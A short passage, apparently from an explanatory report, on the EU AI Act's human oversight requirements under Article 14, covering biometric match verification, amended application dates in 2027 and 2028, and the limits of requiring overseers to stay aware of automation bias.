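For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

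Under the amending regulation of July 2026 on EUR-Lex, these requirements will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI connected with products under the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 14 would cover the company's research model only if it counted as a high-risk system.

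Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but sets no hit rate they must reach. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. Awareness may also not be enough, since warnings did not stop Jain's raters from copying the AI's mistakes. A company could learn more by adding outputs the AI has misjudged to its overseers' work and counting how often they override it.
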